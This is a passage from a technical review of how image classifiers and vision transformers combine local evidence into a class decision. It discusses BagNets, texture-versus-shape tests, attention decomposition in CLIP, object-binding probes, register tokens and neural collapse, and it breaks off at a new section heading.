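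The third test measured interactions between parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares and selected every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They replaced the selected squares with their own average colours, first one at a time and then all together. In a purely additive network, the joint change in the logit equals the sum of the separate changes, so they measured the correlation between the two. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but the deeper and more accurate networks showed more. The correlation could miss some interactions, because it would still be perfect if the joint change were always exactly half the sum.

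Finally, they used the BagNets' evidence maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from the other networks. Hiding the 100 squares (8 by 8 pixels each) with the most evidence in the 17-pixel BagNet's maps, about an eighth of the image, lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.263. The best of four standard explanation methods, which had full access to ResNet-50, lowered it only to 0.379. The two kinds of network evidently depend on many of the same regions. This test shows which parts matter, but a network that combined those parts configurally could give the same result.

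Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks at least partly follow a bag-of-features strategy. Their evidence is strong for VGG-16 and weaker for the deeper networks, which were also less sensitive to the hidden squares.

### Texture against shape

Fur and elephant skin are textures, patterns whose statistics are much the same from place to place. Textures suit an additive classifier well because every piece of fur is evidence for "cat" wherever it lies. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks rely more on texture than on shape by making images in which the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified the original photograph as a tabby cat with 71.1% probability and the repainted version as an Indian elephant with 63.9% probability.

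The full test by Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 such images from 16 categories. All four tested networks had classified the source images correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose a category. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Across the study's nine experiments, 97 people took part.

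"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" also describes a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the class. This training raised the network's share of shape answers from 22% to 81%. When the smallest BagNet, which uses 9-pixel windows, was trained and tested on the stylised images, its top-five accuracy fell to 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for the ResNet-50. An ordinary convolutional network can therefore learn to use evidence that 9-pixel windows don't contain, but training on ImageNet gives it less reason to do so.

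*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion about texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the repainted images kept pieces of contour and colour from the texture source, so an "elephant" answer need not come from texture alone. The texture also covered both the object and the background. In the four-position example, elephant skin would add to the elephant score at all four positions, while the cat's features could add to the cat score at only three. In the human experiment, the answer buttons showed silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a network's preference between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much it needs either one.

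They measured that need by suppressing one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Texture smoothed | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
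| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP transformer | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 with basic training relies mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces this reliance. However, their comparison of texture and shape is uneven because, by their measures, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture in the images, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. The finding that the network can do without much of the texture is therefore better supported than the ranking of the two cues.

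Even if the correction is right, it does little to weaken the additive view, because a network can add up local shapes as easily as textures. The 3 by 3 shuffle moves pieces about 75 pixels wide, yet the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. The 6 by 6 shuffle, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also cuts through many local features. Only about one in forty of the possible 33-pixel windows lies entirely within one piece, compared with about two-thirds of the 9-pixel windows. The steep drop in accuracy therefore counts against a network that adds up tiny bits of texture, but it is compatible with one that adds up features the size of an eye or an ear.

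*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems with the repainted images. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed. When all ImageNet classes were allowed as answers, networks' average accuracy was 4% for the shape and 21% for the texture, so the test compares two cues that networks mostly fail to recognise. Kim and colleagues made a new set in which each image clearly shows either a shape or a texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means texture only, ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on the new set, compared with 0.77 on the older images. But they chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, so the new score may not reflect the network's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

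### When the scores at each position are not local

An additive last step doesn't show that the evidence was local. Average pooling and a linear layer would also turn the output of the ears-above-eyes filter described earlier into a sum of scores, even though the one score that matters depends on how the whole face is arranged. The order of the final vectors doesn't affect the logit, but rearranging parts of the photograph would change the vectors themselves.

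In ordinary networks, the receptive fields are wide enough for this. The *receptive field* library, published with *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, lists widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, both wider than a 224-pixel photograph. Luo and colleagues showed that pixels near the edge of such a field have little influence, so the scores may still be more local than these widths suggest, but we can't tell how local from the derivation.

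Karjauv measured how far evidence spreads by covering the object. In Swin and MaxViT, two transformers that pool their patch tokens, at least one position outside the box around the object had the correct class as its top score in about 90% of ImageNet photographs. When the object was covered, the share fell to 35.8% for Swin and 37.9% for MaxViT, so in most of these photographs the correct background scores depended on the object. Three convolutional networks started lower, at 34.5% to 55.3%, and fell less, to between 24.6% and 34.7%, which suggests that the scores at each position in these networks depend more on that position's own region.

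Covering an object also makes an image unnatural, which can itself change the scores. In one photograph of a garden spider, covering the spider switched some positions on the web from "spider web" to "garden spider". Those positions did not switch when an image generator removed the spider instead, but they did when the same mask was then applied to the edited picture. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a drop of more than 50 points is hard to explain if the scores in these transformers are purely local.

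### Splitting the class score into parts

The sum over positions shows where evidence for "cat" is stored in the last layer, but not whether it came from something like an ear or something like fur. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, also split the class's weight vector into a few directions that are meant to correspond to parts:

w = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Each direction gives a separate map of scores. For a cat, one map might highlight the ears and another the fur. Adding the maps and averaging over positions gives the original logit, apart from the constant b.

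To find the directions, Tan and colleagues collect the final vectors from many images of one class and apply non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates each vector as a sum of a few shared directions, using no negative numbers, so one direction can't cancel another. They then scale the directions so that their sum is as close as possible to w. Some difference always remains, and they divide it among the directions so as to change the maps as little as possible.

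The parts add up exactly to the network's output, but so would the parts from countless other splits. For example, the vector (2, 4) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 4), but also of (1, 1) and (1, 3). An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the network itself treats ears and fur as separate contributions. The wide receptive fields are a problem here too, because a high "ear" score at a position may depend on pixels far from the ear.

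Transformers that classify from the class token don't average over positions at the end, although attention does add up contributions from the patches. In *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of additivity in these models. A wavelet transform splits a photograph into a blurred version and three images of fine detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), which add up to the original. They ran each of the four through a vision transformer separately and added the final class tokens. The classifier was 13% accurate on these sums, compared with 79.2% on the whole photographs.

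When they instead learned a weight for each of the four tokens, accuracy recovered to 77.5%. They take this as a sign that the representations combine approximately linearly. But the blurred version received a weight of 2.02, and no other weight exceeded 0.43 in absolute value. A blurred cat still looks like a cat, so most of the recovered accuracy may come from that one image. Each of the four images also covers the entire photograph, so the experiment doesn't test whether evidence from separate parts of the cat adds up.

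## The view that attention shares whole-object information among patches first

In a transformer, a single attention step can bring information from any patch into any other. On this view, the patch tokens exchange information block after block, long before the class token gathers any. Eventually the tokens at the ear, whiskers and paws each represent a cat as well as their own part. The class token then only has to collect information that many patch tokens already contain.

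If attention shares whole-object information among patches first, the last step could be a plain sum, as in the additive view, and the class could still depend on how the cat's parts are arranged.

### The class token's update as a sum

In each block, attention adds this vector to the class token:

update = Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢ Wₕ zᵢ

Here h indexes the attention heads and i the tokens. The vector zᵢ is token i as it enters the attention step, Wₕ is a matrix that stays the same for every photograph, and αₕᵢ is the weight the class token gives token i in head h. In each head, each patch thus contributes its own vector multiplied by Wₕ and αₕᵢ.

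The sum is exact once the network has run on a photograph and the attention weights are fixed. Computing those weights is the only non-linear part of the step, and the rest is multiplication and addition.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied this to CLIP's whole image encoder. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final class token equals its starting value plus everything that attention and the MLPs added to it. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "An image of a cat", so each term in the sum has its own "cat" score. Before the comparison, CLIP rescales the class token by the token's mean and spread, which Gandelsman and colleagues measured during the run and treated as constants.

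An exact sum does not isolate local evidence, however. Suppose that one head in the last block attends to three tokens, with these invented values:

| Token | Attention weight | Cat score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Whiskers | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Carpet | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

The total is 8, and the ear seems to supply half of it. If the ears are covered and the weights stay the same, but the cat scores fall to 0, 6 and 1, the new total is 0 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. Covering the ears lowers the total by 6, although the ear's token contributed only 4. The other 2 came from the ears through the whisker and carpet tokens, which had taken in information about the ears in earlier blocks. In a real network the weights would change too, because they must add up to one and depend on what the class token already contains.

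### When the class token gathers

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet photographs. In a CLIP model with 24 blocks, replacing everything the MLPs had added to the class token lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing what attention had added in all but the last four blocks also made little difference, but accuracy collapsed when they replaced the last four as well. The class token therefore receives most of what matters for classification in those four blocks. This fits the view well, since the patches have the first 20 blocks to exchange information.

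The test measures only direct effects. The later blocks still ran on the original activity, so an early block could have influenced what later heads attended to without the test detecting it.

The heads also add different kinds of information. For each head in the last four blocks, Gandelsman and colleagues searched 3,498 short descriptions for those that best accounted for the variation in the head's output. One head's list included wildlife, dogs and cats, while others listed textures, shapes or colours. They then removed the heads they had labelled as responding to location and tested the model on a bird classification task with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest group of photographs rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so some of the gain may have little to do with the labels. Still, the class token seems to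 collect several properties of the image, including textures, rather than only a whole-object category, such as "cat", that the patches already share.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, used the same terms to find where in CLIP an object's identity is easiest to read. They used hand-drawn boxes around objects in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. For each box, they averaged one kind of vector over the patches inside it and checked which category name was closest to the average. The table shows how often that name was correct.

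| Vector taken from each patch | CLIP Base, 16-pixel patches | CLIP Large, 14-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Token entering the last block | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Output of the last attention step at that patch | 35.7% | 37.9% |
| Token leaving the last block | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Contribution to the class token in the last block | 43.1% | 47.1% |

Apart from the attention weights, a patch's contribution depends only on the token that enters the block, so that token must already contain much of the information about the category. Comparing the token directly with the category names reveals almost none of this information, but the matrices Wₕ convert it into a form that matches the text. The contributions are better evidence for the view than the direct comparisons, because they are what the class token receives.

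The attention weights, which set how much each head and patch counts, complicate the interpretation of these contributions. When Liu and colleagues left the weights out and used only the transformed tokens, accuracy was 8.4% in the smaller model and 7.4% in the larger. The weights depend partly on the class token. If the class token already contained information that the photograph shows a cat, it could give more weight to the heads and patches that match "cat", and the contributions would then reflect information from the class token as well as from the patches.

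The weights also account for much of the localisation. In the smaller model, the patch whose contribution best matched the category name lay inside the object's box in 65.7% of cases, compared with 21.8% without the weights. Because Liu and colleagues averaged over each box, we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether the ear's token alone represents a cat or "cat" appears only when the ear, eyes and fur are added together.

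### Reading a class from single patches

Vilas and colleagues applied the logit lens to each patch separately in three standard transformers trained on ImageNet. In the last block, the correct class scored highest for between 61% and 73% of patch tokens. As described earlier, that share fell to almost zero when they cut attention between patches. It did not change when they instead stopped the patches from attending to the class token. The patches evidently get the class from one another rather than copying it from the class token.

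Vilas and colleagues also removed all patches outside the object before the first block. The share of the object's patch tokens whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Even a patch in the middle of a cat seems to use information from outside the cat, although the drop may partly reflect that the model wasn't trained on images with most of their patches missing.

Readings from earlier blocks are more useful than readings from the last block for testing whether patches share whole-object information before the class token gathers it. A model that classifies from the class token does not use the patch tokens after the last block. The last block also applies the same matrices to the patch tokens as to the class token. If the ear's token attends to the rest of the cat in that block, it may therefore come to encode the class at the same time as the class token does, which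 is too late to contribute to the decision.

In Joseph's picture of a cat in a toilet, the patches on the cat still read as "dog" before block 9 and read as "cat" before block 10. If the blocks are numbered from 0 to 11, as is usual in such software, the class token could still collect "cat" from the patches in blocks 10 and 11.

The change from dog to cat may not have come from patches sharing information. Block 9 also contains an MLP, which processes each token separately, and Vilas and colleagues found that MLPs in the second-to-last blocks push tokens strongly towards particular classes. The early "dog" may not mean much either, because ImageNet has many breeds of dog and only a handful of domestic cats, so a vector that represents little more than "furry animal" could easily have a dog as its top class. This single image shows that patches can have a readable class before the last block,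 but not how often they do or at which block this usually happens.

The logit lens can also go wrong for whole models, as it did in the inverted maps that Schaffer and colleagues found. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) read the patches differently. They studied models that pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, and measured how highly the language model ranked the name of a part, such as "ear", at the patches showing that part. They tested 2,840 parts in 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal.

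Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between a part's patches and the rest of the image. The scores fell slightly when they blocked it only in the language model, and sharply when they blocked it in CLIP as well. They conclude that most information about a part comes from attention inside CLIP between the part's patches and other patches. This suggests that the patches at a cat's ear can represent even "ear" clearly only after they receive information from the rest of the cat.

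The name of the whole object was about as easy to read from a part's patches as the name of the part, as expected if the ear's token had gained information about the cat and kept its information about the ear. But the score for each part came from its best patch, so the others may have contained much less. When Takishita and colleagues blocked attention only inside CLIP, the language model recovered most of the loss. CLIP therefore normally shares information early, but later layers can still identify the parts by combining patches that each contain little information.

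### The head that switched a cat to a dog

Joseph's best-known result concerns the gathering step. She switched the answer from tabby cat to Border collie at head 4 of layer 11, the last block if the count starts at 0, by replacing only the head's output at the class token, which is a weighted sum of vectors from all the tokens. The attention weights suggest that this head collected information mainly from the cat's ears and face.

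For this photograph, information that distinguishes the cat from the dog reaches the class token through this head. But the result is compatible with more than one view, because the vectors the head took from the ears could have described pointed ears, a whole cat, or both.

One photograph also establishes little about the head. Joseph's description suggests that the picture contained both a cat and a dog, so the two logits may have been close, and a modest change anywhere could have reversed their order. A search through many heads may well find one that reverses such a close result, and the search could find a different head for another photograph. Joseph calls this one the "Cat-Dog Decider Head", but lists as an open problem whether it also determines the answer for other images that contain both animals. Testing this would require repeating the replacement on many photographs, counting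 how often the answer changes, and comparing the result with the same replacement in other heads.

### How the network links patches of one object

If every patch shared information equally with every other, the cat's tokens would take in a lot of information about the carpet. For the patches to build up a description of the cat, attention has to give more weight to patches from the same object, and the network needs some representation of which patches belong together.

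Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for one by training probes on pairs of patch tokens. Each probe had to decide whether the two patches came from the same object. For tokens x and y, the two main kinds compute

linear: w · x + w · y + b
quadratic: xᵀWy + b

and convert the result into a probability. The linear probe gives each token a score of its own and adds the two scores. The quadratic probe multiplies entries of one token by entries of the other, so it can detect whether they match.

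Suppose, for example, that one entry of each token is +1 for patches on a cat and −1 for patches on a dog. The sum of two entries is +2 for two cat patches, −2 for two dog patches and 0 for one of each. Because the mixed pairs fall in the middle, no single threshold separates them from the matching pairs. The product is +1 for matching pairs and −1 for mixed pairs, so a threshold of 0 separates them. Attention computes its similarity scores from products like this, so it could use such a signal.

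The quadratic probe did much better than the linear one from the middle layers on, reaching 90.2% at best in DINOv2-Large, a transformer that learned without labels by matching different views of the same image. Always answering "different" gives 72.6%, since most pairs come from different objects, and a simple threshold on the distance between the two vectors gives 77.16%. An ImageNet classifier of the same size reached 84.2% and CLIP 82.9%, but a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learned to fill in hidden patches, reached only 76.3%. The strength of the signal therefore depends on the kind of training and not on the architecture alone.

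The signal also contains more than the class of each patch. A probe that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes did worse. In a test picture with two identical red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2-Large distinguished one car from the other. This distinction increasingly faded in the last layers, so the information about which patches belong together is clearest before the end of the network.

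Whether the network uses the signal is less certain. In the middle layers, the correlation between attention weights and the probe's scores was 0.163 in one case and 0.201 in another, which means that the scores accounted for only about 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues then isolated the component of each token that the probe relies on, and shuffled it among the patches at layer 18. They retrained simple classifiers to divide the image into labelled regions, and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones:

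| | Before | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, regions by class | 44.14% | 39.20% |
| Overlap, regions by individual object | 35.14% | 28.19% |
| DINOv2's training loss | 0.6182 | 0.6749 |

Replacing each patch's component with the average across its object instead, using the true object outlines, raised the overlap for individual objects to 37.02%. For regions grouped by class, half-strength averaging helped slightly, but full averaging did not.

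These results suggest that later layers depend on something in this component. But the component may contain more than the same-object signal, and one would have to shuffle an unrelated component of the same size to know how much of the damage is specific to this one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the signal improves performance. They also did not measure classification, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether a transformer needs to link the cat's patches to answer "cat".

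Later studies examine what the probe detects. *I Walk the Line* (2026) uses objects with the same shape, colour and texture, so that the probe can't rely on patches looking alike. It finds that the signal depends on whether an object's border continues from one patch to the next, even after accounting for similarity and closeness. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) controls for object size and the distance between patches, which are related in natural photographs. Its title suggests that the signal reaches only a limited distance. If nearby patches are linked more reliably than distant ones, an ear may share information more easily with an eye than with the tip of a tail.

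Both studies still use a probe whose matrix is learned from labelled objects, and such a probe can find a relation that the network never computes. Li and colleagues' probe may have done this, since it did better than one built from the model's own attention matrices. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) therefore looks for the signal in the vectors that the attention heads compare.

### Tokens that store information about the whole image

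In large transformers, a few tokens have a special role in this exchange. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2.4% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had a norm, or length, roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens became distinct around block 15 of 40 and mostly appeared in uniform areas of the image, where the network loses little information by overwriting a patch because its neighbours look much like it.

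Darcet and colleagues tested what the tokens contain by training a classifier on one randomly chosen token from each image. They did this for ImageNet, a collection of pet photographs, and other datasets.

| Token used | ImageNet | Pets |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary patch token | 65.8% | 47.8% |
| One high-norm patch token | 69.0% | 94.1% |
| Class token | 86.0% | 96.9% |

The high-norm tokens held less information about their position in the image. A probe identified their position in 22.8% of cases, compared with 41.7% for ordinary tokens. The network seems to reuse these tokens, replacing information about a single patch, such as a bit of carpet, with information about the whole image.

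The figure for ordinary tokens may matter even more for this view. A patch in this model is 14 pixels wide. The best BagNet, which uses 33-pixel windows all over the image, reaches only about 61% on ImageNet. The two models differ greatly in size and training, so the comparison is not fair, but the token for a randomly chosen patch of fur or carpet could hardly identify one of 1,000 classes two times in three unless it had absorbed information from elsewhere in the image. This does not show whether the class token takes that information from the ordinary tokens.

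Darcet and colleagues then trained models with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the network discards at the end. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The network apparently has to store information about the whole image somewhere, but not necessarily in the patch tokens. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and gets comparable results by adding registers to a trained model without retraining it. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that registers solve only part of the problem, because background patches can still serve as shortcuts to the class.

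In models with registers, the gathering step can bypass most patches. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last block, the class token attended mainly to patches in the two smaller models and more to registers in the two larger ones. The researchers then restricted the last attention step to one kind of token. In the small models, patches alone gave nearly the same output as all tokens. In the largest, registers alone came closer to the full output than patches alone did, and a classifier trained on the full output did poorly when given only the patches' contribution.

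This partly supports the view, because the large models do combine information from across the image before the last step. But they seem to keep the result in a few storage tokens, whereas the view is that many patches of the cat come to represent the whole cat. Storing information this way also limits what the sum over patches can show. If the ear's information entered a register in block 15 and the class token read the register in block 40, the sum for the last block would attribute the contribution to the register and none of it to the ear.

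*Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers also represent the class token and the patch tokens differently. Attention makes the two kinds of token more alike, but the rescaling of the inputs before each attention step sharply lowers their average similarity, to near zero or below. The patches remain similar to one another. Rescaling can separate the two kinds because they have their largest values in different entries, which it can strengthen or weaken. A classifier built for the class token may therefore miss class information in a patch token, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with CLIP.

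Marouani and colleagues gave each kind of token its own weights for the rescaling, which made the patches more useful for labelling regions of an image. The average overlap rose from 64.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 85.4% to 85.1%. The gain is small, but it suggests that describing the whole image and describing one place in it compete to some degree when all tokens share the same weights.

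If patches had finished sharing whole-object information by the middle of the network, which patches are kept should matter less the later the rest are deleted. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) tested eight models by deleting all but about 10% of the patch tokens before the first block or before block 3, 6 or 9. They repeated this with 1,000 random selections per image and calculated how much each patch raised the probability of the model's original answer. In seven of the models, the patches had similar rankings at every depth, with average correlations between 0.75 and 0.91, and the most important patches lay mostly on the object, even late in the network.

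The exception was SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text that has no class token or registers. It forms its high-norm tokens on patches, so random deletion can remove them. When Wyatt and colleagues protected the five highest-norm tokens from deletion, the importance of patches outside the object fell by up to 62%. When they removed the class token and registers from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, its predictions collapsed.

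The stable rankings count against the idea that patches all over the image become interchangeable, but not against the idea that patches within the cat share information. The rankings also give only the order of the patches, so the differences between patches could shrink with depth without changing the correlation. The classifiers in this experiment use the average of the remaining patch tokens alongside the class token, so a patch on the cat could affect the answer directly even if the class token already contained all the information needed to classify the image.

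## The view that late layers replace local features with abstractions

The three views described so far concern how a network combines local features into a class, while this one concerns what happens to the features afterwards. On this view, later layers replace them with more abstract features. For example, whiskers help an intermediate layer detect a cat's face, later layers use the face, and the whisker signal fades because no later step depends on it. Similarly, someone adding 3, 4 and 5 can forget the 3 and the 4 after reaching 7, and nobody could recover them from the 7 alone.

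This view fits how features change with depth. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used human labels for thousands of transformer features and found more colours and lines in early layers and more objects in later ones. But new features can appear without the old ones disappearing. In a plain convolutional network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so anything a layer doesn't pass on is lost. But residual connections can carry a simple feature forward, so anyone who applies the view to networks with these connections has to explain why training would remove that feature.

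### Why training to classify favours discarding

Training photographs of cats vary in fur colour, position and lighting but have the same label, so training pushes the network towards a cat score that hardly changes with these differences.

However, the network could keep information about fur colour and still produce a steady score. Each logit depends only on the component of the final vector along that class's weights. In ResNet-50, the final vector has 2,048 entries and there are 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on any logit. The network could encode fur colour along those directions without losing accuracy.

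A stronger reason comes from training networks past the point where they classify nearly all their training images correctly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) did this with three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and found a pattern they called neural collapse. The final vectors of all training images in a class converged on the class's average. The averages became equally long and equally far apart, and each class's weights lined up with its average. The networks then in effect chose the class with the nearest average.

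Suppose a toy model has two classes, cat and dog, and its final vector has two entries. The first entry represents cat versus dog, and the second represents dark versus white fur. If the cat logit equals the first entry, it doesn't include the information about fur color that is in the final vector.

| | Before collapse | Near collapse | Full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark cat | (1, 3) | (3.16, 0.03) | (3.16, 0) |
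| White cat | (1, −3) | (3.16, −0.03) | (3.16, 0) |
| Dark dog | (−1, 3) | (−3.16, 0.03) | (−3.16, 0) |
| White dog | (−1, −3) | (−3.16, −0.03) | (−3.16, 0) |

Collapse can be measured by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between them:

(mean squared distance of images from their class average) / (mean squared distance of class averages from the overall average)

In the table, this ratio falls from 9 to 0.00009 and then to 0. At full collapse, all cats have the same representation, so no later computation could distinguish a dark cat from a white one. If the second entry had represented whiskers instead of fur, the information about whiskers would also be lost.

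Collapse can help classification when vector length is fixed, because any length used for fur colour is unavailable for the class. All the vectors in the table have a length of about 3.16. Putting all of that length into the first entry raises the cat logit from 1 to 3.16 without larger weights.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for networks that rescale their vectors to a fixed length and train with a penalty on large weights. In deep enough networks, the best possible weights produce approximate collapse, which becomes tighter as depth grows. Depth helps because many small steps incur a smaller total penalty than one large step. For example, to multiply a number by eᵃ, each of L layers can multiply it by about 1 + a/L. The squares of the added weights, each about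 a/L, then sum to about a²/L, which shrinks towards zero as L grows.

For blocks with the usual two-layer MLP, the proof works only if the penalty weakens with depth. The proof also describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. However, collapse did increase with depth in experiments with networks of 2 to 34 blocks.

### Where collapse stops short

The theorem is about training images, and new photographs behave differently. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained several convolutional networks until the representations of their training images had largely collapsed. The representations of test images stayed much more spread out in every case. The paper gives the example of a network that learns only to separate animals from objects, with five classes in each group. If full collapse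 placed every new image on one of two points, no classifier using those points could exceed 20% accuracy on the ten classes.

Partial collapse can also make retraining less effective. When Hui and colleagues retrained such networks to distinguish the finer classes, versions that had collapsed further on their training images were less accurate. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least. Neural collapse is therefore better evidence about the very end of a network than about late layers in general.

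Even training images may keep more information than the ratio suggests. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, so that cats and ships, for example, shared a label. After the network had collapsed to five groups, each group still contained two small clusters that matched the original classes. A new linear classifier trained with these clusters as labels identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy on test images. The result resembles the middle column of the table, where fur colour is a hundred times weaker but still perfectly readable. But cats and ships look very different, so their separation doesn't show that information about a detail such as whiskers would also survive.

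### Which images end up close together

Collapse applies to classifiers, mainly to their last layer. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) examined early, middle and late layers in four models, two of which were not trained to classify.

| Model | Architecture | Parameters | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | 304 million | Classify images |
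| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 350 million | Classify images |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 1,136 million | Match views of an image, without labels |
| iGPT | Transformer | 1,362 million | Predict the next pixel |

Mahaut and Baroni measured three low-level properties in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Edge density is the share of pixels that an edge detector marks as edges. Colour warmth compares red and blue. Texture complexity is the spread in how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, which is smaller in smooth pictures than in rough ones. For each property, they selected the 100 images with the highest values, 100 from the middle and the 100 with the lowest, which gave nine categories.

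Mahaut and Baroni then found the ten nearest neighbours of each selected image according to a layer's vectors, and counted how many shared at least one category with it. The share would be 15.2% if the images were arranged at random, but it was more than 48% in the early layers of all four models. It fell sharply in the late layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In iGPT it rose to 51% in the middle layer before declining slightly. The same split between models appeared when they tested each property separately.

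The toy table shows how such a fall can happen. Before collapse, the dark cat's nearest neighbour is the dark dog, at a distance of 2, while the white cat is 6 away. Near collapse, the white cat is 0.06 away and the dark dog is more than 6 away, so the dark cat's nearest neighbour is now the animal of the same class instead of the one with the same fur colour.

A second test used photographs that several people had named, and measured how many names neighbouring images shared. This overlap grew with depth in ViT, ConvNeXt and DINOv2, but in iGPT it stayed low and peaked in the middle layers. DINOv2's late layers therefore group images both by what they show and by their colours and textures. A network can evidently form abstract features without losing low-level ones. For a photograph of a dog, the neighbours in DINOv2's late layer were dogs outdoors, mostly on similar grass. ConvNeXt's neighbours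 were also dogs, but some were on logs or wooden floors.

Mahaut and Baroni also compared the models with each other, using a measure called information imbalance:

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A)

Here A and B are layers and N is the number of images. The value is near 0 if nearest neighbours in A are also nearest neighbours in B, and near 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated. A late layer of DINOv2 predicted the neighbours in ViT's layers with values of 0.4 or lower, compared with about 0.6 in the other direction. DINOv2 thus seems to contain information that ViT lacks, which Mahaut and Baroni suggest may include low-level features.

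They attribute the differences to the training objective. A network that predicts the next pixel needs the colours of nearby pixels through its final layers, while a classifier no longer needs them once it has identified the class. The architecture doesn't explain the pattern, because ViT is a transformer like DINOv2 and iGPT but behaves more like ConvNeXt. Size might explain it, because the two models that kept low-level information have more than three times as many parameters as the two that lost it. The models were also trained on different data.

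A comparison of similarly sized models suggests that training plays a role, but a more complicated one. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed striped patterns at 36 orientations to transformers with about 300 million parameters, and measured how closely differences between each model's vectors matched differences in orientation. In the masked autoencoder MAE, the match was still improving at the last layer. In DINOv2, it lasted until about 60% of the way through the layers. In AIMv2, which learned to predict image patches and text in sequence, it had collapsed by 10% of the way through. AIMv2's training resembles iGPT's more than a classifier's, so low-level organisation doesn't survive in every model that learns by prediction.

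The properties in Mahaut and Baroni's test also describe whole images. A drop in shared edge density means the late layers of classifiers no longer group images by how many edges they contain. The test does not measure whether those layers still represent a particular edge, such as one at the tip of a cat's ear.

### Single units in VGG-16 and in rats

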